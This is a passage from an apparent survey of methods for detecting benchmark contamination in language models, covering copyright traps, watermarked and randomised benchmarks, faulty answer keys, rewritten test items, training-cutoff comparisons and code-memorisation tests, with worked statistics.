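
### Copyright traps

Meeus and colleagues tested planted text on a larger scale. They inserted a different trap sequence into each of 7,500 public-domain books. Most of these sequences came from a language model, and the rest were excerpts from the books themselves. The books then formed a small part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tried to distinguish the generated traps from similar sequences that they had left out of the training data. Their best method compared the model's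 loss on each sequence with a reference model's loss. It achieved these AUROCs:

| Length of trap | 10 copies in the book | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Long traps with many copies helped, raising the AUROC to as much as 0.748, while two existing methods reached only 0.513 and 0.524 on books without traps. But even at 0.748, an unused trap looks more familiar to the model than a used one about a quarter of the time, so a single trap is not enough to prove that a model was trained on a particular book. Unusual wording made traps easier to detect. For the longest and most repeated traps, the AUROC rose from about 0.65 for predictable sequences to 0.8 for the least predictable.

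The model was small for the amount of text it processed, and larger models tend to memorise more. However, a trap needs repetition to work, and developers often remove repeated text before training. Meeus and colleagues expect most traps to survive because developers usually remove duplicate documents, while searching for repeated passages within documents takes a lot of computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes near-copies of a trap, which a filter for exact repeats would not catch.

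Online publishers can hide traps in parts of a web page that readers do not see, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler collected one. Hidden traps suit news sites better than benchmarks, because even if a benchmark's author attached one to every item, anyone who extracted only the questions and answers would not copy the traps.

### Watermarked benchmarks

A mark in the wording of the questions is harder to remove. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, propose the following procedure:

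1. Before publication, the author has a language model reword each question. At each position, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list.
2. The author raises the scores of green tokens by an amount δ, which makes the model more likely to choose them.
3. An evaluator later feeds the published questions to a suspect model and records which token it considers most likely at each position.
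4. The evaluator counts how many of these predictions are green. Without exposure to the benchmark, about half should be.

A language model reworded one question with a watermark as "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", and 73% of the tokens in that version are green. When the same model reworded the question without a watermark, 47% were.

The effect on a contaminated model is small, but the evaluator can measure it over many tokens. In one test, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. The distance from 50%, in standard errors, is:

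z = (0.53 − 0.50)·√47,000 / 0.5 ≈ 13

Chance would almost never produce such a result.

Sander and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. In some of the 10,000 training steps, they replaced ordinary text with three watermarked benchmarks: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which contain school science questions, and 5,000 questions from MMLU. The table gives the p-value and the rise in accuracy:

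| Steps on the benchmarks | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | p = 0.001, +4.3 points | p = 0.06, +3.1 points | p = 0.000002, +5.1 points |
| 8 | p = 0.000003, +9.5 points | p = 0.00003, +9.9 points | p < 10⁻¹², +10.2 points |
| 16 | p < 10⁻¹², +18.2 points | p < 10⁻¹², +24.9 points | p < 10⁻¹², +23.5 points |

The test detected every leak that raised the score by more than five points. It was least sensitive on ARC-Challenge, which has the fewest tokens. The p-value fell as the score rose, so the test indicates inflation as well as exposure, at least in this experiment. The p-value does not give the probability that the model was not trained on the benchmark, although Sander and colleagues describe it as an upper limit on that probability.

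The same few copies may be harder to detect in larger training runs, such as CroissantLLM's, which used 300 times as much text. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) found that the green-token test missed benchmarks that had a moderate watermark (δ = 2) and appeared four times in 2 billion tokens of training data. The paper's own method, STAMP, detected them. With STAMP, benchmark creators publish one reworded version of each item, keep others private, and test whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the published versions.

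The green-token test also works best if the suspect model splits text into the same tokens as the model that reworded the questions. It needs the suspect model's prediction at every position, so the developer of a closed model may have to run the test. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a test that needs only text the model generates. The secret key is a random selection of word pairs, and the evaluator checks whether the model uses the words in those pairs together at a different rate than the words in unselected pairs.

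Rewording questions to add a watermark can damage a benchmark. Some ARC-Easy questions lost coherence when they were watermarked, although three Llama models ranked in the same order on the original and watermarked versions. A mathematical statement or a piece of code may have too few possible wordings to hold a watermark. Courts apply merger when there are similarly few ways to express an idea. A developer who wants to hide a leak can also reword the questions again.

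### Randomised answers

*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2025) puts the random choice in the answer key. Each question has several correct answers, and the published key contains only one of them, chosen at random. For example, a question might ask for 7 × 8 and tell the model to add either 0 or 1 at random. Both 56 and 57 are then correct, but the key lists only one.

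If every item has r equally likely answers, even a perfect solver can expect to match only 1/r of the keys. With two answers per item, a model that has not seen the keys should therefore score about 50% at most. On 200 such items, the chance that a perfect solver would match 120 or more keys is about 0.003, so a score of 60% is strong evidence of a leak. Ishida and colleagues report that the method accurately detected contamination across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods.

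The benchmark still measures ability. A model that solves a fraction *a* of the items should score about *a*/*r*, so an evaluator can estimate *a* by multiplying the score by *r*, although the random keys make this estimate less precise.

A weak model can benefit from a leak without exceeding the 50% limit. Suppose a model gives one of the two correct answers on 80 of the 200 items, and 60 of those answers match the published key. Its score is only 30%. But without a leak, each correct answer would have an even chance of matching the key, and the probability of at least 60 matches would be about 0.000004. An evaluator should therefore check how often the correct answers match the key, as well as whether the score exceeds 50%.

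Neither check is likely to catch leaked worked solutions that were written without the published key. A blogger might explain how to solve every question and choose their own random answers. A model trained on that post could solve more questions but would match the key no more often than any other solver of the same ability.

### Faulty answer keys

Most benchmarks contain no deliberate marks, but their mistakes can serve a similar purpose. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. When an item's answer key is wrong, a model gets the point if it recalls the key but loses it if it works out the right answer.

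Suppose reviewers find 20 wrong keys in a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, and a model gives the wrong answer in the key for 9 of them. An independent solver might be right 70% of the time and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options. It would then match each faulty key with probability 0.3/3, or 0.1, and would match two of the 20 on average. If the items are independent, the chance of at least nine matches is:

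P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(20, i)·0.1^i·0.9^(20−i), summed from i = 9 to 20, ≈ 0.00006

Each match with a wrong answer in the key can multiply the odds that a model recalled the answer by up to 10 (1/0.1), if a model solving the question would give that wrong answer 10% of the time. For a correct answer that the model would find 70% of the time, the multiplier is at most about 1.4 (1/0.7).

The figure of 0.1 is the weak point, because wrong answers are rarely spread evenly. Many questions have a common wrong answer, which the person who wrote the key may have given, and so may models that learned from similar textbooks and websites. If these shared mistakes raised the probability of a match to 0.35, at least nine matches would occur about 24% of the time and would be no evidence of a leak.

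An evaluator can estimate the true figure by giving the same 20 items to control models that cannot have been trained on the benchmark, such as models that predate it. If the suspect model matches nine faulty keys, that is unremarkable when the controls match seven on average, but suspicious when they match two. The controls also help to distinguish keys that are wrong because of a typing error from those that reflect a popular misconception, which are less useful as evidence. The controls should be about as capable as the suspect model, because weaker models make different mistakes, but such controls are hard to find when the only uncontaminated models are old.

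Nobody seems to have published exactly this test, but Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) came close in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. Their task is to choose the dictionary sense of a word in context, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. Three lexicographers reviewed suspicious labels in a benchmark from 2022, and their decisions changed 211 of them. On those items, Claude Fable 5's accuracy was 75.8 percentage points higher with the new labels than with the old ones. (Another Claude model answered 18 items that Fable 5 declined.) If no answer counted as correct under both sets of labels, at most about 12% of the answers can have matched the old ones, so there is little sign that the model had memorised them.

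The selection of items weakens this result. The researchers used a panel of models, built around GPT-5.5, to decide which labels the lexicographers should review. The panel probably would not have flagged a wrong label that its models had memorised, so the test may have missed the errors that would reveal a leak.

Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses and scored the same answers against both the benchmark's original labels and the fully corrected ones. The corrections raised GPT-5.5's score by 4.0 points and Claude Fable 5's by 3.9, but lowered the score of SANDWiCH, an older specialised system, by 1.5. SANDWiCH had evidently matched the original wrong labels more often than the corrected ones.

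A leak could explain this, but so could errors in ordinary training data. The researchers corrected the labels in SemCor, a standard training corpus for this task, and retrained three other older systems on it. The systems' scores rose by several points, so systems can learn an annotator's typical mistakes without being trained on a test item.

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are another source of arbitrary details. Islam and colleagues hid one wrong option and asked three leading models to supply it from the question and the options before it. The models guessed the exact option much more often on three public benchmarks than on newly written questions. They sometimes guessed it on the new questions too, which the researchers attribute to patterns in the options. For example, 40 is easy to guess after 10, 20 and 30.

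The success rate on new questions is an imperfect baseline, because different people wrote the public benchmarks, whose wrong options may follow more regular patterns. Older control models would help here too.

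## Testing models on rewritten and newly written items

Faulty keys and odd wrong options are useful only if a benchmark contains them. Researchers can test any benchmark by giving the model equivalent items that were not in its training data and checking whether its score drops. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to find how many pages he writes in a year. If the letters have four pages instead, the answer changes from 624 to 832, which a model will get if it multiplies but may miss if it recalls the original answer.

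This test needs only the model's answers. The score on equivalent unseen items estimates p_g in the mixture formula. Subtracting it from the score on the original benchmark gives the score inflation, even if the evaluator does not know which items leaked. But the subtraction works only if the new items are as difficult as the old ones and the leak has not also improved the model's accuracy on the new items.

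### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues tried to meet the first condition by commissioning GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models, after reading three GSM8K problems with the required number of steps. Other people then solved each problem, and the researchers discarded it if the solver's answer differed from the writer's. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

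Several checks suggest that GSM1k matched GSM8K well. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was no harder for them. Two older models with no exposure to GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but they were so weak at mathematics that there was little room for a difference.

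The largest drops on GSM1k were about eight percentage points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. For a model that solves about 80% of each set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. An eight-point drop is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but a two-point drop could be.

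Models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's wording tended to have larger drops, which is evidence that memorisation partly explains them. *Excess Separability* points out that a drop could also result from imperfect matching, or from a model adapting to GSM8K's style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the GSM1k results do not separate contamination from other causes.

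The leading models' small drops do not show that their training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from leaks. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not the problems leaked, which makes p_m − p_g small.

Later models have made this comparison less useful. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the GSM8K test set. A model that can solve 94% unaided can gain at most six percentage points from a leak. The GSM1k researchers also committed to publishing their problems by June 2025 at the latest, and once published, those problems can leak into training data too.

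Other researchers use GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three open models' scores on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and all six differences were within ten points. That range is too wide to rule out score inflation as large as the biggest drop on GSM1k. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Earlier studies had reported severe drops, including one of up to 65% from a single added clause, but in these tests the stronger models' performance held up under most changes to wording and format, and only GPT-4o mini's collapsed when the researchers added distracting text.

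### ConStat

If new items are harder than the originals, every model will do worse on them. ConStat, the method of Dekoninck and colleagues, corrects for this with 20 reference models, which provide an independent baseline for the normal relation between two benchmarks:

1. Score all the reference models on the original benchmark and on the comparison benchmark.
2. Sort the two lists of scores and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on. Fit a smooth curve H through the pairs.
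3. Score the suspect model M on the comparison benchmark, and use the curve to predict its score on the original.
4. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual score.

The result is the estimated inflation:

δ = S_original(M) − H(S_comparison(M))

In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the comparison. Because the original is harder, the curve predicts that a model scoring 60% on the comparison would score only 37% on the original. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points. Subtracting the two scores directly would give only 12 points.

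ConStat uses bootstrapping to test whether δ could be due to chance. It repeatedly draws random samples of the reference models and the items, with replacement, and recalculates δ each time. The spread of the results gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the true inflation is zero or less.

The researchers used three kinds of comparison benchmark:

| Comparison benchmark | How they obtained it | What an unusually large drop suggests |
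|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | GPT-4 Turbo rephrased the originals | The model depends on the exact wording |
| New items of the same kind | GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 1,000 for each benchmark | The model depends on the particular items |
| Another benchmark for the same skill | They chose an existing one, such as MathQA for GSM8K | The model's performance is specific to one benchmark |

Researchers tested ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated by training each on half of a benchmark. Using new items, ConStat detected 98.4% of the models. The best of five older methods detected 70.5%, even though the researchers had tuned that method on items known to be clean. Using reworded items, ConStat detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. Because all 61 models were contaminated, these figures do not measure how often ConStat would wrongly flag a clean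 model.

The estimates also closely matched the measured inflation (r² = 0.94), which the researchers defined as the gap in scores between the leaked half of the benchmark and the other half. If the leak also raised scores on the other half, neither the estimates nor the measured inflation would include that gain.

Rewording problems removes only part of the effect of a leak. Among the contaminated GSM8K models that the rewording test detected, estimates of score inflation from new problems were on average 2.28 times as large as those from reworded problems. The rewording test missed the models trained on reworded problems and those trained for only one pass through the leaked data. The test with new problems missed only one GSM8K model, whose real inflation was about five points.

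In 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues then applied ConStat to public models. None of the reference models did significantly worse than expected on reworded items, but several did on new ones. They estimated that Mistral 7B's score of 39% on GSM8K was 8.3 points too high and that Llama 3 70B's score on ARC was 6.6 points too high. Three models at the top of a public leaderboard had GSM8K scores inflated by about nine points. Their inflation may reflect selection among many versions rather than a leak.

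The third kind of comparison is the hardest to interpret. Phi-2's GSM8K score was 36 points higher than expected from its MathQA score, but the researchers doubt that a leak explains this. MathQA may put a small model trained for reasoning at a disadvantage because it requires an immediate choice between options, whereas GSM8K lets the model write out its reasoning.

ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so its estimate will be too low if those models benefited from the same leak. An evaluator who tests a model stronger than all the references must extrapolate the curve. A model may also score unusually well on items it wrote, so the items GPT-4 Turbo wrote are unsuitable for testing that model.

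### Before and after the training cutoff

Some websites keep adding problems of the same kind, so an evaluator can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. In March 2023, the engineer Horace He reported testing GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones, according to his report.

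Roberts, Thakur and colleagues studied this more systematically in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, using problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in relevant public GitHub repositories. They then estimated how GPT-4's pass rate depended on this count and on the problem's difficulty rating, separately for problems from before and after September 2021.

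Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing on Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds on Project Euler. If GPT-4 had a 30% chance of passing, a one-unit increase would correspond to a chance of about 31% on Codeforces and 39% on Project Euler. After the cutoff, the researchers found no significant association.

Comparing the associations between popularity and pass rate is more informative than comparing only the pass rates. New problems might be harder, which would lower the pass rate without any leak. Widely discussed problems might also be easier in ways the ratings do not capture, but that should help GPT-4 after the cutoff as well. A leak explains why popularity mattered only for older problems.

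GPT-4 solved none of the 73 Project Euler problems from after the cutoff, so its success on them could not vary with their popularity. The researchers had asked for the final number without a program, and many of the problems require calculations that are impractical without one. Recall is therefore a plausible explanation for GPT-4's successes on problems from before the cutoff.

The Codeforces evidence has some weaknesses. Newer problems have had less time to spread on GitHub, which could make an association harder to detect. The mix of topics and difficulty ratings did not change significantly at the cutoff, but the median length of the public test inputs rose from 18 to 38 characters, so the problems may have changed in other ways. Roberts and colleagues also asked the models to recall problem titles, and their success did not depend on how often a problem appeared on GitHub.

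The method needs a reliable cutoff date, but OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Testing a newer model also requires newer problems.

### Inconsistency without a leak

A model may solve an original item and fail on a rewritten version simply because it makes occasional mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency on 544 newly written questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four closely related variants.

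The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Because the questions were new, recall of leaked answers cannot explain the difference.

Much of this difference comes from the stricter scoring rule. If each answer has a 97% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, all four answers will be correct 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The models could therefore score about 86% without being worse at the variants than at the original questions.

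A single failure on a rewritten item is weak evidence of contamination. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of solving any item in either version of a 1,000-item benchmark. It will solve the original but fail the rewritten version of about 29 items (1,000 × 0.97 × 0.03), and do the reverse for about 29 others. An evaluator who counts only the first group will find about 29 items that appear memorised, even though average accuracy is the same on both versions.

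These figures probably overstate inconsistency on ordinary text benchmarks. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the exam contains a larger share of difficult questions than a random selection would.

### Small changes to known code

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks by making progressively larger changes to each item. They reworded tasks written in English, and in tasks that contained code they replaced variable names with random ones. Their hypothesis is that performance on a memorised item falls abruptly when the item changes, while a model that has generalised declines gradually. They therefore measured the largest drop between two consecutive levels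 of change, where m_j is the average performance at level j:

sensitivity = max over j of (m_j − m_(j+1))

If performance at five levels is 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.35, the sensitivity is 0.45, the drop between the third and fourth levels.

StarCoder's sensitivity on APPS, a collection of programming problems, was about 0.8, far higher than its sensitivity on other code-generation benchmarks or other models' sensitivity on APPS. The researchers list APPS among StarCoder's training data, which suggests that the model memorised it. But they also list CodeContests, on which StarCoder's sensitivity was not unusual, so sensitivity is not a dependable sign of exposure.

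Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs from which an older model recited code, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a set of security flaws and their fixes, it was below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from these benchmarks. They also give a less reassuring explanation, that a model trained on many copies of an item may learn to tolerate small changes to it without being able to solve other items.

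Low sensitivity is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a benchmark, because a model that gives the same answer to every item would also have a sensitivity of zero. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that barely understands a task may fail after a harmless change to an item.

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, added a measure of familiarity and a newer benchmark (GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from 2023) as controls. They changed buggy Java functions without altering what the code did, for example by replacing variable names with synonyms, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or rewriting `a == b` as `b == a`. Models had ten attempts at each original bug and ten at each changed version.

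| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, changed | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |

If the changes merely confused the models, they should do worse on both benchmarks. Claude and GPT-4o did worse only on Defects4J, as expected if they had memorised some of its fixes. GPT-4o mini's success fell more on GitBug-Java than on Defects4J, so its drop on Defects4J is not evidence of a leak. The GitBug-Java figures are based on only 37, 17 and 15 bugs, and the models may have seen that benchmark, because their training data extend to October or November 2023.

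The results also have a selection effect, because De Koning and colleagues included only bugs that the model had fixed at least once in ten attempts at the original. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, whichever version it receives. It will fix the original at least once 40% of the time, and in those cases its average success rate will be 12.5%. On the changed version it will be 5%, so the results will show a drop of 7.5 points that the changes did not cause. StarCoder2, the weakest model tested, fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, and selection could account for most of that drop. Ten more attempts at the original bugs would have shown how much of each model's drop came from selection.

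The effect is smaller for models with high success rates, and it cannot explain the most extreme cases. In one of these, Claude fixed a bug in all ten attempts at the original version and in none of the ten at the changed version.

For the four open models, the researchers compared each drop with the log-likelihood the model assigned to the original file, which they used as a measure of familiarity. All four had their largest average drop among the most familiar fifth of the bugs, which supports memorisation as the cause. But within the more familiar half of the bugs, the correlations between familiarity and drop were modest, from 0.17 to 0.40, and the highest was not statistically significant. Three models also had larger drops on the least familiar code, where memorisation is an unlikely cause. A drop with high familiarity is therefore better evidence of a leak than a drop alone, although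 conventional code can look familiar even if it was not leaked.

### When a model answers the old question

A wrong answer to a rewritten item is more revealing if it would have been right for the original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, looked for such errors by changing what a task requires while keeping its appearance. For instance, a task to list all words longer than n letters might become one to list all words shorter than n letters. GPT-5 altered one element of the reference solution and then wrote a task description to match.

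Their Harmful Memorization Index multiplies two quantities. The first is the average similarity between the model's answers to the rewritten tasks and the original solutions, measured by syntax trees and edit distance. The second is the relative drop in accuracy:

index = similarity × max(0, 1 − accuracy on rewritten tasks / accuracy on original tasks)

On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of relatively difficult Python tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity of 0.213 and a relative drop of 0.444, so its index was 0.095. If a model's performance does not drop, similarity may be legitimate reuse of a standard solution. A drop without similarity looks more like a general failure.

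The researchers checked whether the rewritten tasks were harder. Four programmers judged 91% of the rewritten tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and 79% of those from BigCodeBench to be about as difficult as the originals. The rest were almost evenly split between harder and easier. The researchers also had GPT-5 reword the original tasks without changing their meaning. On BigCodeBench, this lowered accuracy by an average of 5.4% in relative terms, compared with 45.9% for the tasks with changed requirements, so the new wording explains little of the larger drop.

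A high index can occur without a leak, and the researchers do not present it as proof of one. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one part of BigCodeBench, its index on the other part rose from 0.072 to 0.182, even though the fine-tuning data did not contain the tested tasks. The model had learned patterns from the training solutions and applied them where they did not fit.

The similarity score is also hard to interpret, because even a correct solution to a rewritten task resembles the original solution, differing in only one element. A more specific check would be to run each failed answer against the original task's tests. If the answer passes, the model has solved the original task instead of the rewritten one. The model may have misread the question, so the evaluator should compare its rate of such errors with the rate for models that have not seen the benchmark.

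*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a suspect model with a reference model and also runs the code they generate. In one example, the suspect model reproduced a function's speed thresholds of 60 and 80 and its allowance of 5 on birthdays. The generated function behaved exactly like the original, but its edit similarity was only about 0.5, so a text comparison alone would have understated the match.

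*E2E-SWE* (2026) has models rebuild whole programs from specifications and measures the share of 12-token runs in their code that also occur in the original repository. For Claude Fable 5, this share exceeded 50% in 30 of 186 tasks and reached 98% in one. Substantial overlap can indicate that a model is recalling code, but it was far from a guarantee that the model had solved the task.

### Separating a leak from other causes

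Each alternative explanation for a lower score on new items needs its own control:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The new items are harder | Have people and unexposed models attempt both sets, or correct for difficulty with reference models |
| The model is inconsistent | Repeat the original items as often as the new ones, and count changes in both directions |
| Rewriting confuses the model | Rewrite items that are too recent to have leaked in the same way, and subtract the drop on those |
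| The new items contain mistakes | Have independent solvers answer them, or run the new solutions against the new tests |

These controls are feasible for school arithmetic but much harder to arrange for a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects.

These tests also cannot reveal a leak that improves performance on the comparison items. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that rewritten items may keep enough of the original's surface structure for memorisation to help. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on semantic duplicates raised scores even on benchmark items whose duplicates the model had not seen.

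If a leak raises accuracy on unseen items of the same kind by g, the model scores p_g + g on the comparison benchmark. On the original, it scores f·p_m + (1 − f)·(p_g + g). The difference is then:

f·(p_m − p_g − g)

Suppose half the items leaked, and the model went from solving 50% of items before the leak to solving 70% of both leaked and unleaked items. The difference is 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.50 − 0.20), or zero, even though the overall score has risen by 20 points. ConStat's difficulty correction would not recover those points, because it also relies on the model's score on the comparison items.

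Testing the model on a different benchmark for the same skill might show that the gain is narrow, but a change of format can easily produce a similar gap, as Phi-2's result on MathQA shows. A developer with access to the training process can train an otherwise identical model without the duplicates and compare the two, which an outsider usually cannot do.

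## Applying the three steps to benchmark items

An evaluator who cannot retrain a model without the suspected leaked data has to judge how strongly a resemblance between two texts indicates contamination. The abstraction-filtration-comparison test looks useful for this because courts use it to decide which resemblances to ignore. It depends on three premises: an examiner can divide a program into elements, some elements should not count, and similarity in the rest is what matters. The first premise holds well for benchmark items that ask for code. The second holds if the evaluator discards elements because they are poor evidence, whether or not copyright protects them. The third often fails because a leak can raise a score without leaving any meaningful similarity to compare.

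### A check for repeated numbers

One MBPP task is to write a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. The benchmark's solution, `test_distinct`, returns `True` if `len(data) == len(set(data))` and `False` otherwise. A Python set keeps only one copy of each value, so the two lengths are equal only if no number repeats. Riddell and colleagues found a function in the Stack, `is_simple`, that makes the same comparison on a graph (a network of points joined by lines), presumably to check whether it contains the same connection twice. The two functions had an edit-distance score of 79 and a Dolos score of 93.

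Abstraction gives the following levels:

| Level | MBPP solution | Graph function |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check whether all numbers differ | Check whether a graph is simple |
| Structure | One function with one input and two possible outputs | The same |
| Algorithm | Remove duplicates and compare lengths | The same |
| Source code | Names `test_distinct` and `data`, outputs `True` and `False`, a written-out `if` and `else`, a stray semicolon | Names `is_simple` and `graph`, outputs 1.0 and 0.0, a written-out `if` and `else`, no semicolon |

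The structure follows from the task, which is to answer a yes-or-no question about one list. The algorithm is less constrained. A programmer could sort the list and compare neighbours, or compare every possible pair, but the set comparison is shorter than either and usually fast. A court would probably filter out the set comparison under the reasoning in *Altai*, which extends merger to the few designs efficient enough to be practical. It could also filter out the algorithm because it is a process.

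The names and outputs differ, so the only shared detail left is the written-out `if` and `else`. MBPP's solution does not need them, because the comparison already produces `True` or `False`, but beginners often write them out anyway. The graph function uses them to return numbers. The semicolon in MBPP's solution would have been better evidence, because Python does not require it and few programmers would add it, but the graph function does not have one. Almost nothing is left to compare, so a Dolos score of 93 is no reason to think that either function came from the other.

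Riddell and colleagues did not count matches like this one as seen, because they required a score of 100. When they lowered the threshold to 90, StarCoderBase's accuracy on the remaining MBPP tasks fell from 33.8% to 32.5%, and at 80 it fell to 29.7%. The lower thresholds may have removed more tasks with leaked solutions, but the decline could also come from removing tasks with common idioms.

An automatic tool can also filter out details that could suggest copying. MBPP's solution for counting the positive numbers in a list mistakenly includes zeros. Another program with the same mistake would be suspicious. However, Dolos ignores the comparison operator, and it gave a perfect similarity score to a function that counts the nines in a list.

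### Filtering as a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio shows why an evaluator should discard the set comparison. For a suspected leak, it is:

P(match | leaked) / P(match | independent)

Suppose a model that recalls MBPP's solution uses the set comparison 95% of the time, and a model that works independently uses it 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, so a match barely changes the odds that a model recalled the solution. If the first model reproduces the stray semicolon half the time and the second adds it 1% of the time, the ratio is 50.

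Filtering treats the ratio for every dictated element as exactly 1. Small departures from 1 could add up over many elements, but a solver who understands the task will get most of those elements right together, so ignoring the departures usually makes little difference.

Some legal scholars also describe originality in terms of probability. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites Vermont and Byron. Vermont would reserve copyright for works that nobody else is likely to produce independently, and Byron ties protection to how improbable a work is given the constraints on its author. On this view, a design that most programmers would choose deserves little protection because others are likely to produce it independently, which also makes it poor evidence of copying.

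Mukherjee and Chang criticise the usual practice of measuring the distance between pairs of works, because a court cannot tell from the distance whether chance would produce the same result. They propose instead a statistical test of whether two collections come from the same source, which often needs only 7 to 20 texts from each. This does not solve the evaluator's problem, because if a model recalled five answers and worked out 95, its answers as a whole could still differ detectably from the solutions people wrote for the benchmark.

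### An item with ten free choices

Suppose a benchmark solution has 40 elements that an evaluator can check. The task dictates 30 of them, and the other ten are free choices, such as names, the order of unrelated steps and the wording of error messages. A model's answer matches 34 elements, an overlap of 85%. All 30 dictated elements match, as they would in nearly any correct solution, so the model matches only four of the ten free choices. Solvers who never had access to the benchmark match three of the ten on average.

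If each free choice has a 30% chance of matching independently, about 35% of independent solutions will match four or more. The probability of exactly four matches is 20.0%. How this compares with a leak depends on how faithfully a model recalls the solution:

| Chance of reproducing each free choice after a leak | Probability of exactly four matches | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.014% | 0.0007 |
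| 50% | 20.5% | 1.02 |
| 40% | 25.1% | 1.25 |

The result is strong evidence against near-verbatim recall but almost no evidence for or against looser recall. The ratio for four matches is highest when the chance of a match is 40%, so this 85% overlap is not good evidence of a leak under any assumption about the model's memory.

Even with a baseline, filtering out the dictated elements makes a real leak easier to detect. Independent solutions match 33 of the 40 elements on average, and the model matched 34, so the difference is one element with or without filtering. But suppose the model had matched eight free choices, for 38 matches in all. An independent solution would match at least eight free choices only 0.16% of the time. Without filtering, someone who gave all 40 elements the same 82.5% chance of matching would calculate a probability of about 2% for 38 or more matches, which makes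 the same evidence look about 13 times weaker.

An evaluator can estimate the baseline by having several people or unexposed models solve the task and counting how often each choice appears. Launder-Bench instead uses the highest similarity among independent projects, which is stricter than an average. The evaluator should also list the elements before looking at the suspect answer. Otherwise the list may contain mostly elements that match, which is the "mining" that worried the computer scientists in the *Harbor* case.

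Language models could do some of this work. *CopyJudge* uses similar models to do it for images, with examples that bring their decisions closer to human preferences. However, a judging model that was trained on the benchmark may misclassify a solution's peculiarities as standard practice and filter out the best evidence.

### Measuring what the original contributes

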